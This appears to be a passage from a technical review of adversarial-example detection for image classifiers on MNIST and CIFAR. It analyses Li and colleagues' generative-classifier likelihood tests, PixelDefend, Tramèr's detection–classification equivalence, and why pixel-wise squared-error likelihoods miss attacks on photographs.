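where κ is the confidence the attacker asks for. Li and colleagues set κ to 0. The penalty then reaches its minimum as soon as the wanted class draws level with its nearest rival, and going further would only increase the distance. The result is an image just across the decision boundary, where the classifier is nearly undecided. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with κ = 0, any further slight change may undo the misclassification.

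Suppose the attack alters a 4 so that the classifier labels it a 9, with logits of −105.0 for 4 and −104.9 for 9, or probabilities of about 48% and 52%. The marginal score is about 104.3, below a threshold of 116.5, so the image would pass the marginal test. But the KL test rejects it because the classifier is far more confident on most clean digits.

The marginal test is not obviously wrong to accept such an image. Li and colleagues found that many successful attacks on generative classifiers were ambiguous to a person too. Altered 4s resembled 9s, and altered 1s resembled 7s or very thin 3s and 8s. Attacks on the discriminative classifiers produced fewer ambiguous digits. If an image could be either a 4 or a 9, it may be probable as handwriting, and rejecting it as uncertain is the right response. However, the researchers judged ambiguity by inspecting sample images themselves and did not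 test how people label them.

The KL test's high detection rate also depends on setting κ to 0. An attacker who raised κ would get a more confident wrong label, and the output would look more like that of a clean digit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that most standard attacks produce examples that are either abnormally close to the decision boundary, as Carlini–Wagner does, or abnormally confident, as PGD does. Both traits are easy to detect, but an adversarial example doesn't need to have either.

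On GFZ's digits, the marginal detection rate was 45.4% at c = 0.1, fell to 11.7% at c = 10 and rose to 49.2% at c = 1,000. Li and colleagues described c = 10 as the attacker's best choice against the classifier and the likelihood tests together. The high rate at c = 0.1 probably has little to do with the attack, because they attacked every MNIST test digit, including those the classifier already got wrong. GBZ mislabels about 2.6% of clean digits, and it mislabelled 2.7% at c = 0.1, so most of the "successful attacks" at that setting were probably ordinary mistakes on badly written digits, many of which already had low likelihood under the model.

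On photographs, the KL test detected only 25.6% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks on GFZ at c = 10, although the attack stops near the boundary, as it does on digits. GFZ mislabels 8.4% of clean CIFAR-binary test images, against less than 2% of clean digits. Its outputs on clean photographs are therefore probably uncertain or wrong more often, so the test needs a looser threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 5%, and an undecided output is less likely to be flagged. The KL test detected 100% of the same attacks on DFX, which mislabels 4.4% of clean test photographs.

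### When the KL test fails

Unlike Carlini–Wagner, PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so it can make the model extremely confident in the wrong label. For DFX on MNIST, the KL test detected 89.8% of successful PGD attacks at ε = 0.2 but only 13.3% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-binary, the rate for DFX instead rose from 69.6% at ε = 0.05 to 100% at ε = 0.1.

Saturation could explain both results, but this is an inference from the formula that Li and colleagues did not test. An output is saturated when nearly all the probability is on one class. The KL test tends to reject such an output as over-confident only if the average output for the predicted class is clearly less certain. DFX is more accurate on digits than on photographs, so its average output on digits is probably closer to certainty. A saturated wrong answer would then look normal on MNIST and over-confident on CIFAR-binary.

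Results for other models fit this account. The KL test's sharpest drops on MNIST came when accuracy had fallen to zero or almost zero:

- For DFZ under PGD, the detection rate was 89.8% at ε = 0.2, where accuracy was 1.0%, and 12.1% at ε = 0.3, where accuracy was 0.0%.
- For the Bayesian neural network under PGD, it was 88.7% at ε = 0.3, 20.4% at 0.4 and 0.2% at 0.5. Accuracy over the same range fell from 0.5% to 0.0%.
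- For GBY, a generative classifier, under MIM, it was 86.8% at ε = 0.4 and 29.0% at 0.5, with accuracy at 0.1% and then 0.0%.

Once an attack has changed the label on every digit, increasing ε further can raise confidence. For DFX under PGD, the detection rate recovered from 13.3% at ε = 0.3 to 42.8% at ε = 0.5. This also fits the explanation, because the KL score keeps rising slowly as the probability left for other labels shrinks, and some outputs would eventually cross the threshold as over-confident. Checking this would require the output probabilities before and after each attack.

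The defender therefore cannot treat 100% detection on one task as evidence that the KL test works for that classifier. On photographs, the test detects every successful attack on DFX at ε = 0.1, but not at ε = 0.05, a smaller and less visible change. There the attack still fools DFX on 99.7% of images and the test misses 30.4% of those, so about 30% of attacks succeed undetected.

### Resisting an attack and detecting it

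On photographs, GBZ's main strength was resisting attacks. Under PGD at ε = 0.1 it still labelled 67.4% of images correctly, against 21.7% for GFZ, 1.0% for the Bayesian neural network and 0.0% for DFX. Its marginal test detected only 14.3% of the attacks that succeeded, so 28% of all attacks (0.326 × 0.857) succeeded undetected, against 72% for GFZ. Nearly all of that difference comes from the classifier rather than the test.

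On digits, DFZ had 0.0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, but its marginal test detected 94.1% of the attacks. Its estimate of p(x) was therefore still useful for detecting attacks that it misclassified. On photographs, the marginal test on DFZ detected only 12.3% of attacks at ε = 0.1.

GBZ's resistance depended heavily on the attack. MIM at ε = 0.1 reduced its accuracy on photographs to 40.4%, compared with 67.4% under PGD. The marginal test rejected 24.0% of the successful MIM attacks, and the undetected success rate rose to 45%. The gap between the attacks was just as large on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where accuracy was 32.5% under PGD and 5.6% under MIM. Both attacks maximise the same loss within the same limit, so the gap suggests that 40 steps of PGD had not found the most damaging images allowed.

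Li and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation the attack needed against each classifier. On CIFAR-binary under PGD, the smallest successful ε averaged 0.20 for GBZ and 0.11 for GFZ. These figures are rough because the attack tried only five values of ε, and an image on which all five failed was counted as 0.3.

It is less clear why GBZ is harder to fool. Li and colleagues tested whether its bottleneck helps by varying the length of the hidden code on MNIST. Code length had a large effect on DBX, a discriminative bottleneck model. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 76.4% with a code of 16 numbers and 20.1% with 128. GBZ showed no clear trend, and its accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 62.0% across four code lengths.

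### Did the attacks fail for the wrong reason?

Gradient masking can make a classifier appear robust. The classifier's gradients are misleading, so attacks that follow them miss adversarial examples that exist. If masking explained the generative classifiers' results, attacks that don't use their gradients should do better than attacks that do.

Li and colleagues tried three such attacks. In the first, the attacker trained a substitute network on the victim's output probabilities, altered images to fool the substitute, and then tried those images on the victim. In the second, the attacker trained the substitute only on labels from querying the victim, 64,000 times on MNIST and 12,800 times on CIFAR-binary. The third, SPSA, estimated gradients numerically from the victim's logits.

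The two substitute-model attacks and SPSA were all less effective than the ordinary white-box attacks. Under PGD at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, GFZ's accuracy was 7.7% when the attacker used GFZ's real gradients, 51.3% with the first kind of substitute and 62.7% with the second. In the SPSA comparison, on 1,000 digits, GFZ kept 68.2% accuracy under SPSA and 4.0% under white-box PGD. On photographs at ε = 0.05, it kept 96.4% under SPSA and 67.7% under white-box PGD. Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to be the cause of GFZ's robustness.

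Transferred images do worse partly because the two kinds of classifier have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested one model on MNIST images that had fooled another at ε = 0.3. GFZ labelled only 24.4% correctly when PGD had made the images to fool GBY, another generative classifier, but 66.5% when the target was DFX. The substitutes in the first two checks were ordinary convolutional networks, which are poor stand-ins for a generative classifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warns that transfer attacks are often weak and need a source model very similar to the target. A failed transfer attack is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is robust.

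That paper also pointed to a warning sign in Li and colleagues' own results. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can erase the digit by turning every pixel mid-grey, so an effective attack should leave no correct labels. GBZ still labelled 11.6% of the digits correctly under PGD at that setting and 27.2% under FGSM, so the attacks evidently missed images that would have fooled it.

GBZ is hard to attack partly because it draws new codes each time it classifies an image, so an attack computed for one set of codes may fail on the next. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that GBZ mislabels a clean digit 5–10% of the time when it classifies the same digit repeatedly. Li and colleagues tested a version of PGD that accounts for this randomness but did not use any knowledge of the detector. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, GBZ's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 35.5%, but the marginal test's detection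 rate rose from 50.3% to 82.2%, so the undetected success rate fell from 21% to 11%. On photographs at ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 67.4% to 57.0% and marginal detection rose from 14.3% to 40.6%, which left the undetected success rate nearly unchanged at about 26%.

The KL test was much less effective against a stronger attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* attacked GBZ on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with a stronger method that targeted only the classifier. Accuracy fell below 5%, close to the 5.6% that Li and colleagues measured under MIM. But the KL test detected only 20% of the new attacks, compared with 91.9% of the MIM attacks. At least 76% of the new attacks (0.95 × 0.80) therefore fooled the classifier undetected, compared with about 8% for MIM.

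## Do the tests survive an attacker who knows about them?

On photographs, likelihood tests gave little or no protection against attackers who took the tests into account. On digits, such attackers caused fewer wrong labels when they also had to pass the test, but they still succeeded on up to a third of the digits they attacked.

An attacker who knows about the detector usually optimizes for both a wrong label and a normal score on the test, with a weight that sets how much the score counts relative to the label. If likelihood fell wherever the classifier was wrong, the attacker would have to choose between the two. A detector-aware attack therefore tests the off-manifold conjecture more directly than a detector-unaware one, which isn't designed to keep the likelihood high.

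### A PixelCNN guarding a separate classifier

Song and colleagues turned the PixelCNN's likelihoods into a detection test by ranking them. They computed the likelihood of every training image and counted how many were no more probable than the new image. The new image's p-value is then

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

where T is that count and N is the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if only 249 of them are as improbable as the new image, p is 250/50,001, or 0.5%.

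If the new image comes from the same source as the training images, every rank is equally likely. Rejecting images with p below 5% should then reject 5% of clean images, whatever the distribution of likelihoods, so the defender doesn't have to assume a bell curve or tune a multiple of the standard deviation. The PixelCNN was fitted to the training images, however, so it might assign them higher likelihoods than new images. Song and colleagues checked for this and found that the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

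The calculation controls the false-positive rate but does not guarantee that the test will detect an attack. Like the marginal test, this one accepts any image with an unusually high likelihood. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the attackers knew the classifier's weights but did not try to raise the likelihood. The test worked best on random noise, FGSM and a repeated version of FGSM. The p-values were also clearly abnormal for Carlini–Wagner attacks and for another attack that searches for a nearby decision boundary.

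Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, repeated the experiment and then changed what the attacker knew. Their PixelCNN gave clean CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.02 bits per dimension. They rejected every image above 4.68, for a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples made by PGD with ε = 8/255.

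When the attacker optimised the likelihood along with the wrong label, the detector caught 0% of the adversarial examples at the same threshold and false-positive rate.

The threshold is 1.66 bits per dimension above the average, so an image can be about 5,100 bits less probable than a typical clean one and still pass. Uesato and colleagues found adversarial examples that didn't need this margin, because the PixelCNN gave them a higher likelihood than it gave the original photographs. The low likelihoods in the first experiment were therefore a by-product of how the attack searched, and an adversarial example need not have a low likelihood.

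### Purifying an image instead of rejecting it

PixelDefend, Song and colleagues' main defence, uses the same PixelCNN to repair images. It replaces each value in the image, one at a time, with the most probable value under the PixelCNN within a fixed distance of the original. An ordinary classifier then labels the repaired image. This procedure only approximates the most probable image within the allowed distance, because finding it exactly is intractable. Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried.

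PixelDefend is hard to attack with gradients because they vanish when backpropagated through its long chain of repairs. Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA, which needs only the outputs. At ε = 8/255, PixelDefend had kept 75% accuracy on images made with FGSM to fool the undefended classifier. SPSA, run against the repair step and the classifier together, reduced that to about 10%. Uesato and colleagues used a faster version of the repair step than the original and acknowledged that this might change the exact numbers.

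"Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks" defines "obscurity" as the gap between a defence's measured risk and its true worst-case risk. At least 65 percentage points of PixelDefend's apparent accuracy were due to obscurity, because the attacks used to test it had missed adversarial examples that existed.

The repair step relies on there being more probable images within a small distance of the one it receives, which also helps explain why the detector failed. An attacker who knows about the detector searches the same neighbourhood for a probable image that the classifier gets wrong. The PixelCNN's training does not rule out such images, because it includes no information about where the classifier makes mistakes.

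### When the classifier and the test share a model

Li and colleagues hoped to remove this weakness by using one model for both classification and detection. They tested this against an attacker who had the training data, could compute gradients through both the classifier and the test, and knew that the classifier draws its codes at random. The attack, a version of PGD, lowered the probability of the correct label, with a penalty in its objective whenever the detection score was above the threshold. They ran it on the bottleneck models, with ε = 0.2 on MNIST and ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-binary.

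The MNIST experiments varied the weight the attacker puts on evading the logit test. At a weight of 0, the attacker ignores the test. The "undetected" columns give the undetected success rate.

| Weight | GBZ accuracy | GBZ logit detection | GBZ undetected | GBY accuracy | GBY logit detection | GBY undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% | 22.0% | 91.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% | 52.0% | 66.9% | 15.9% |
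| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% | 93.3% | 17.2% | 5.5% |

As the weight rises, the detection rate falls but the classifier's accuracy rises. No weight made both low, and Li and colleagues concluded that the attack "cannot break both the classifier and the detector simultaneously". But the attacker doesn't need both to be low across the whole test set, because the attack succeeds on any digit that gets the wrong label and passes the test. For GBZ, the share of such digits rose from 6% to 22% as the weight went from 0 to 1. At a weight of 10 it fell back to about 8%, because the attack then put so much weight on passing the test that it seldom changed the label. Some of that 8% may not be due to the attack, since GBZ also mislabels some clean digits.

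For a weight of 1, the paper reports exactly the same accuracy and detection rate for both models. This may be a copying error, so the 22% may be right for only one of them.

However, an attacker with a copy of the system can try all four weights on each digit and keep any version that works. If the attacks at the other weights only succeed on digits where a weight of 1 also succeeds, GBZ's rate stays at 22%. If each weight succeeds on different digits, the rate could be as high as 53%. GBZ's random codes would make trying every weight slightly less reliable.

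Li and colleagues also ran attacks that targeted the marginal test or the KL test. The next table compares undetected success rates for an attacker who ignores the test and one who targets it. Both attackers allow for the random codes. The weight is 0.1 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-binary.

| Task and classifier | Test | Attacker ignores the test | Attacker targets the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GBZ | Marginal | 11.5% | 33.1% |
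| | Logit | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| | KL | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| MNIST, GBY | Marginal | 7.2% | 29.8% |
| | Logit | 6.3% | 15.9% |
| | KL | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-binary, GBZ | Marginal | 25.5% | 37.6% |
| | Logit | 23.6% | 38.3% |
| | KL | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-binary, GBY | Marginal | 55.8% | 66.6% |
| | Logit | 55.3% | 69.5% |
| | KL | 36.5% | 39.7% |

On digits, knowing about the marginal test roughly tripled the attacker's success against GBZ and quadrupled it against GBY. The marginal test did worse than the logit test here, and a third of attacked digits got past it on GBZ. A different weight might have raised that share further, as it did for the logit test.

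### Did the KL test really hold?

There is reason to doubt the attack that makes the KL test look much sturdier on MNIST, because targeting the test left the attacker slightly worse off. Against GBZ, it left the detection rate at about 91% and raised the classifier's accuracy from 35.5% to 45%. An attacker who knows about a test can always ignore it, so knowing about it cannot make the best possible attack worse. The search evidently failed to find images as good as those the simpler attack found.

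The stronger attack on GBZ in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* supports this doubt. The KL test caught only 20% of its successes, at the larger ε of 0.3, although the attack wasn't designed to evade the test. So the 91% detection rate in Li and colleagues' experiment is a result for one method of searching for adversarial examples.

Running several tests together would have helped against the attacks that Li and colleagues tried. When the attacker targeted the marginal test on GBZ's digits, the KL test still caught 91.3% of the successful attacks, so at most 4.5% of all attacked digits could have passed both. But each of these attacks targeted only one test, and an attacker who faced all three could include all three in the penalty.

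### The hole in the density

On CIFAR-binary, the attacker faced much less of a trade-off between evading detection and fooling the classifier. When the attack targeted the logit test on GBZ, the detection rate fell from 45.1% to 7.8%, while accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 58.5%. On GBY, detection fell from 22.6% to 1.8%, while accuracy rose from 28.5% to 29.2%. The test rejects 5% of clean training images, so it rejected GBY's adversarial images less often than clean training images. About 70% of the attacked images for GBY were misclassified and passed the test.

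Li and colleagues described GBY as seemingly robust to this attack because its accuracy went up, but the increase was under one point and GBY was already poorly protected. Even the plain PGD attack, which accounted for neither the random codes nor the test, had an undetected success rate of 65% against GBY's logit test.

The weight hardly mattered on photographs either. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10,000 and got almost the same results, with accuracy near 60% for GBZ and 30% for GBY, and logit detection rates near 6% and 1%. They conjectured that the attack had found the same "hole" in the model's density at every setting. The adversarial images are close to the region the model scores as normal, but the model mislabels them. They took this as a sign that this region may be a poor match for where photographs really lie, and again blamed the squared pixel error.

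The form of the penalty fits this explanation, because the penalty is zero whenever the detection score is below the threshold. Once the search reaches an accepted region, multiplying the penalty by 10 or 10,000 changes nothing unless the attacker has to leave that region to get a wrong label. This seems to have happened often on MNIST, which is why raising the weight made so many more attacks fail there. On CIFAR-binary, the attacker could apparently find wrong labels without leaving the accepted region.

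The results support only a narrow version of Li and colleagues' claim. For the logit test on MNIST at ε = 0.2, this version of PGD could evade detection only by causing many fewer misclassifications, and it succeeded on at most about 22% of digits at any one weight. The claim doesn't extend to photographs, and a stronger search might do better on digits too. Li and colleagues didn't present their classifiers as secure against every attack, and they noted that other researchers had already attacked VAEs successfully.

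### What a strong detector would imply

It is hard to tell from one failed attack whether a detector is strong or the attack was weak. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr proves that a robust detector could be used to build a robust classifier, although a very slow one. Researchers have a fairly good idea of how robust they can currently make a classifier, so a detection result that implies a much more robust one is probably wrong.

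The proof needs a strict definition of success. A classifier with a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε. Suppose this holds for a photograph of a frog with ε = 8/255. One can then build a classifier with no option to reject, which labels the frog correctly after any change of up to 4/255:

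1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, use its label. The image is within 8/255 of the original, so the label must be "frog".
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within 4/255 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search in the second step always finds an image, because the detector accepts the original photograph, which is within 4/255 of the altered one. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within 4/255 of the altered one. It is therefore at most 8/255 from the original, so its label must again be "frog".

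The distance halves for much the same reason that an error-correcting code can correct only half as many errors as it can detect. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector for ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently, so it may reject many clean images that lie close to a decision boundary.

The PixelCNN detector shows how the check works. Tramèr uses a conservative estimate:

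robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on clean images

Against the detector-unaware attack at 8/255, the PixelCNN had a false-positive rate of 1% and missed 0.3% of attacks. If it guards a classifier with 92% clean accuracy, like the one Song and colleagues attacked, these rates, taken at face value, imply that there is a classifier with an estimated 90.7% accuracy under any attack of up to 4/255. The best such classifier Tramèr knew of, trained without additional data, reached about 79%. Comparing these figures would have shown that the detector was suspicious, without anyone designing the attack that reduced its detection rate to zero.

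Tramèr applied the same reasoning to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art, mainly because most had been tested only against fixed attacks. Testing against a detector-aware attack wasn't always enough, though. One MNIST detector reportedly did well against such an attack for L2 perturbations of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

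Li and colleagues' classifier is among the 12. Tramèr credits it with at least 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 26/255, or about 0.1, when the best ordinary classifier had 44% at half that distance. The 80% probably comes from a variant that models features extracted by VGG16 instead of pixels, which Li and colleagues tested on all ten classes. With GBZ built on features from VGG16's ninth convolutional layer, the error rate on clean images was 8.2%, the false-positive rate was 5%, and the KL test missed 6.7% of FGSM attacks at ε = 0.1. These add up to 19.9%, leaving about 80%. The figure cannot come from the generative classifiers on CIFAR-binary, because their tests missed most attacks at that ε. The attackers in the VGG16 experiment did not know about the detector, and Li and colleagues thought it unlikely that the variant would resist every attack on the whole system.

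Good detection of large perturbations is more plausible on MNIST. The best MNIST classifier in Tramèr's comparison still had 94% accuracy at ε = 0.25, so in principle a slow detector could be about as robust at ε = 0.5. This is consistent with the likelihood tests doing much better on MNIST.

### Why the proof doesn't settle the matter

The classifier in the proof would be too slow to use. To label a rejected image, it has to find an accepted one nearby, and this search is intractable for a detector built from a deep network. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector that is much more robust than any practical classifier. Such a detector could exist if unlimited computing time were enough to make a classifier far more robust.

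Tramèr doubts this but does not claim to have disproved it. His main argument is that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. The classifier in the proof uses the detector unchanged and needs no more training data. A very strong detector would therefore mean that searching harder at test time can make up for missing data, and Tramèr knew of no method that does this.

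The proof also requires a distance measure under which the combined size of two small changes is at most the sum of their sizes. The largest change to any pixel and L2 distance both meet this requirement. The usual measure of size for an adversarial patch, a sticker that covers part of an image, does not, so the result does not apply to patch detectors.

Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee for every perturbation within a set limit, so their results don't depend on how strong the attack was. Tramèr compared a certified classifier and a certified detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier guaranteed the correct label on 39% of images at 4/255, and the detector guaranteed either the correct label or a rejection on 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. He considers this comparison less informative than the others, because unlimited computing time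 probably would help with certification. Even so, the option to reject images let these defences handle perturbations about twice as large with similar success, as the proof would suggest.

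## Why does a pixel-by-pixel likelihood describe photographs poorly?

The autoencoder's likelihood depends mainly on the squared differences between the decoder's image and the input, summed over all pixels. On photographs, these differences are probably already so large that a small attack hardly changes the total. This could explain the weak detection on CIFAR-binary, which Li and colleagues blamed on the squared-error likelihood.

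### What squared error measures

From a code z, the decoder produces an image μ(z). The model then treats each pixel value of the input as the decoder's value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the densities of all the pixel values and taking the logarithm gives

−log p(x|z) = ‖x − μ(z)‖² / 2σ² + constant

where ‖x − μ(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences. If σ is the same for every pixel, a threshold on this quantity is simply a threshold on the total squared error. The full score also counts how plausible the code is, which we can leave aside here.

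A pixel-by-pixel likelihood depends on the sum of the squared errors, not on where the errors are. The errors form lines if the decoder misses the veins of a leaf, and they are scattered if an attacker adds speckle, but both images get the same likelihood if their squared errors have the same sum.

Let r be the reconstruction error, x − μ(z), and let η be the perturbation. If the code stays the same, the squared error after the attack is

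‖r + η‖² = ‖r‖² + 2⟨r, η⟩ + ‖η‖²

where ⟨r, η⟩ is the sum over all pixel values of r times η. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the reconstruction error, the positive and negative products cancel and the middle term is about zero. The table works through this case for a photograph and a digit. Li and colleagues did not report reconstruction errors, so the values of 0.10 and 0.08 are only illustrations.

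| | Photograph | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixel values | 3,072 | 784 |
| Typical reconstruction error per value | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Change to each value | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Squared error before the attack | 30.7 | 5.0 |
| Squared error added by the attack | 7.7 | 70.6 |
| Squared error after the attack | 38.4 | 75.6 |

The attack raises the photograph's squared error by a quarter and multiplies the digit's by 15. Whether a test can detect the attack depends on how much clean images vary. Suppose the typical error on clean photographs ranges from 0.07 to 0.13, because an airplane against a clear sky is easier to reconstruct than a frog among leaves. Their squared errors range from 15 to 52, so the attacked photograph's 38.4 is within the normal range. If the typical error on clean digits ranges from 0.06 to 0.10, their squared errors range from 2.8 to 7.8, and the attacked digit's 75.6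 is far above that. A real attack on a digit would add less, because most of the pixels are black and can't get any darker. But even if half the pixels didn't change, the total would be about 40, still well above the clean range.

FGSM matches this calculation most closely because it changes nearly every value by the full ε. Doubling ε quadruples the added error, so detection should improve abruptly once the perturbation is about as large as the reconstruction error. On photographs, GFZ's marginal test detected 5.9% of successful FGSM attacks at ε = 0.05, 17.4% at 0.1 and 99.3% at 0.2.

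### When an attack reduces the error

We can reasonably assume that random noise is uncorrelated with the reconstruction error, but an attacker who uses a generative classifier's gradients chooses the perturbation η for its effect on the likelihoods.

Suppose each class has one fixed reconstruction, μ_cat and μ_dog, and the classifier picks the class with the smaller squared error. The perturbation changes the cat error minus the dog error by

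2⟨μ_dog − μ_cat, η⟩

The ‖η‖² term is the same for both classes, so it cancels. The likelihood tests rely on the size of the perturbation to reveal an attack, but only its direction affects the label. To turn "cat" into "dog", the attacker has to move the pixels towards the dog reconstruction relative to the cat reconstruction, which tends to make the middle term negative for "dog". The term is certain to be negative if η points straight from μ_cat to μ_dog and the photograph started closer to μ_cat. Once the label has changed, the dog error largely determines both the marginal and the logit score.

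On a photograph, a weak correlation is enough to hide the attack. With a reconstruction error of 0.10 and a change of 0.05 per value, a correlation of −0.25 between the two makes the middle term

2 × 3,072 × 0.10 × 0.05 × (−0.25) = −7.7

This cancels the 7.7 that the perturbation adds, so the squared error stays at 30.7. On the digit, even a correlation of −1 would leave an error of 0.22 per pixel, or 38 in total, which is far above the clean range. An attack can avoid raising the squared error only if its typical size is at most twice the reconstruction error. This calculation leaves out the new codes that the encoder produces for the altered image, which may reduce the error further.

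Li and colleagues' transfer experiments are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-binary at ε = 0.2, the logit test detected 33–44% of successful direct PGD attacks on the four generative classifiers and 50–80% of successful PGD attacks transferred from networks trained to imitate those classifiers. Either a negative middle term or a smaller total perturbation in the direct attacks would produce this gap, and the detection rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

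### A small shift can cost more than an attack

Squared error is also a poor measure of whether two images look alike. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, pointed out that a small shift that a person would barely notice can cause a large pixel-wise error. For example, if an image consists of one-pixel stripes that alternate between 0.3 and 0.7, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes all 3,072 values by 0.4. The squared distance is 3,072 × 0.16, or about 492, which is 64 times the squared distance for the attack that changed each value by 0.05.

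Real photographs have the same problem in a milder form. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, took the top-left 28×28 pixels of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They shifted this window diagonally by one to four pixels and found the original image closest to each shifted one. In one example, a shift of two pixels made a different photograph the closest match.

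A pixel-by-pixel likelihood heavily penalizes a decoder that places an edge one pixel too far to the left, even if the image looks right. The decoder cannot place every edge and leaf exactly from a code of only 128 numbers, so even clean photographs have large errors. The threshold has to be loose enough to accept those errors, and an attacker can use that slack to get adversarial examples past the detector.

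Larsen and colleagues saw the effect of misplaced pixels when they trained an ordinary VAE on 202,599 photographs of faces. The faces in the dataset are aligned by features such as the eyes, and the VAE drew the central part of each face sharply. It blurred the areas further from the centre, where hair and background do not line up between photographs.

### Why a PixelCNN detected smaller changes

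A PixelCNN also computes its likelihood on pixels, yet it detected 99.7% of PGD attacks at ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) when the attacks weren't designed to evade it. The autoencoder's likelihood tests missed most attacks on photographs even at larger ε values of 0.05 and 0.1. Computing likelihood on pixels therefore can't by itself explain the failure, and the two models predict pixels very differently.

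The autoencoder has to predict all 3,072 values from the code, with the same σ everywhere. A PixelCNN predicts each value from the actual values before it, and its uncertainty can vary from pixel to pixel. In a patch of clear sky, that uncertainty can be very small.

Suppose that where the image is easy to predict, the PixelCNN's prediction has a standard deviation of 2 steps on the 0–255 scale, and an attack moves the value by 8 steps. For a bell curve, a deviation of 4 standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by 4²/2, or 8 nats. For an autoencoder with σ = 0.10, which is 25.5 steps, the same change lowers it by about 0.05 nats. Among leaves, the PixelCNN might be no more certain than the autoencoder, but detection doesn't require evidence from every pixel. About 440 values that each lower the log-likelihood by 8 nats would be enough to push an average photograph past the threshold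 that Uesato and colleagues used. The actual drop per value would differ, because the attack also alters the neighbouring pixels that the prediction depends on.

A PixelCNN can also represent two separate possibilities for a pixel. At the edge of a wing, the next value might be 220 for sky or 90 for wing. With a single Gaussian centred on the average, 155, the same averaging that blurs images makes a grey that is neither sky nor wing the most probable value. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu avoided this in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) by giving each of the 256 possible values its own probability. They found this discrete distribution easy to learn, and it performed better than a continuous one.

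Raw scores from continuous and discrete models are not directly comparable. A continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high density on 8-bit images by putting a narrow spike on each of the 256 values. Theis and colleagues described the usual remedy of adding uniform noise one step wide to every value during training and evaluation. The average log-density on the noisy images then cannot exceed the average log-probability that the corresponding discrete model assigns to the originals.

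Uesato and colleagues built a version of PixelDefend that used a mixture of logistic distributions, which is a sum of smooth bumps, instead of a separate probability for every pixel value. This made the likelihood easier to optimise. They report that Song and colleagues had tried to raise an image's likelihood by following gradients through the 256-way version and had lowered it instead. Following the gradient worked with the smooth version. A model whose likelihood is hard to optimise may therefore seem safer than it is, because an attacker can use a smoother model in its place while searching.

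The attacked classifiers differed too. Song and colleagues attacked a separate network, so the attack was not designed to keep the PixelCNN's likelihood high, whereas Li and colleagues' main attacks used the gradients of the model that supplied the likelihood. Li and colleagues' transferred attacks suggest that this difference was not the main reason for the gap. When they made PGD attacks on an imitation network at ε = 0.05, the logit test detected only 5–11% of those that fooled a generative classifier.

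This comparison is imperfect because the imitation network was trained on the generative classifier's outputs, and the detection rate covers only the attacks that transferred. The PixelCNN experiments also used all ten classes and different thresholds. Still, the autoencoder missed most attacks even when they did not use its gradients, so its coarse pixel predictions are the more likely cause of the misses.

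### What a good average likelihood leaves open

If the autoencoder's pixel model is too coarse, it is tempting to look for a model with a better likelihood or more realistic samples. Theis and colleagues showed that these two qualities can come apart almost completely in high dimensions. Their best-known example, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, starts with an excellent model p and a terrible one q that produces only white noise. The combined model is

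0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Suppose a model generates noise 99% of the time and otherwise samples from an image model with density p. The density it assigns to any image x is at least 0.01 p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than p's. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, this gap is at most about 0.002 bits per dimension, while the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats.

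A model can also generate convincing photographs but give new photographs a very low likelihood, for example if it stores the training images and adds a little invisible noise to them. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeated the noise example and proposed judging generated images one by one instead of scoring the whole distribution. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that, in practice, models with better log-likelihoods often have slightly worse scores on FID, a standard measure of how realistic generated images are.

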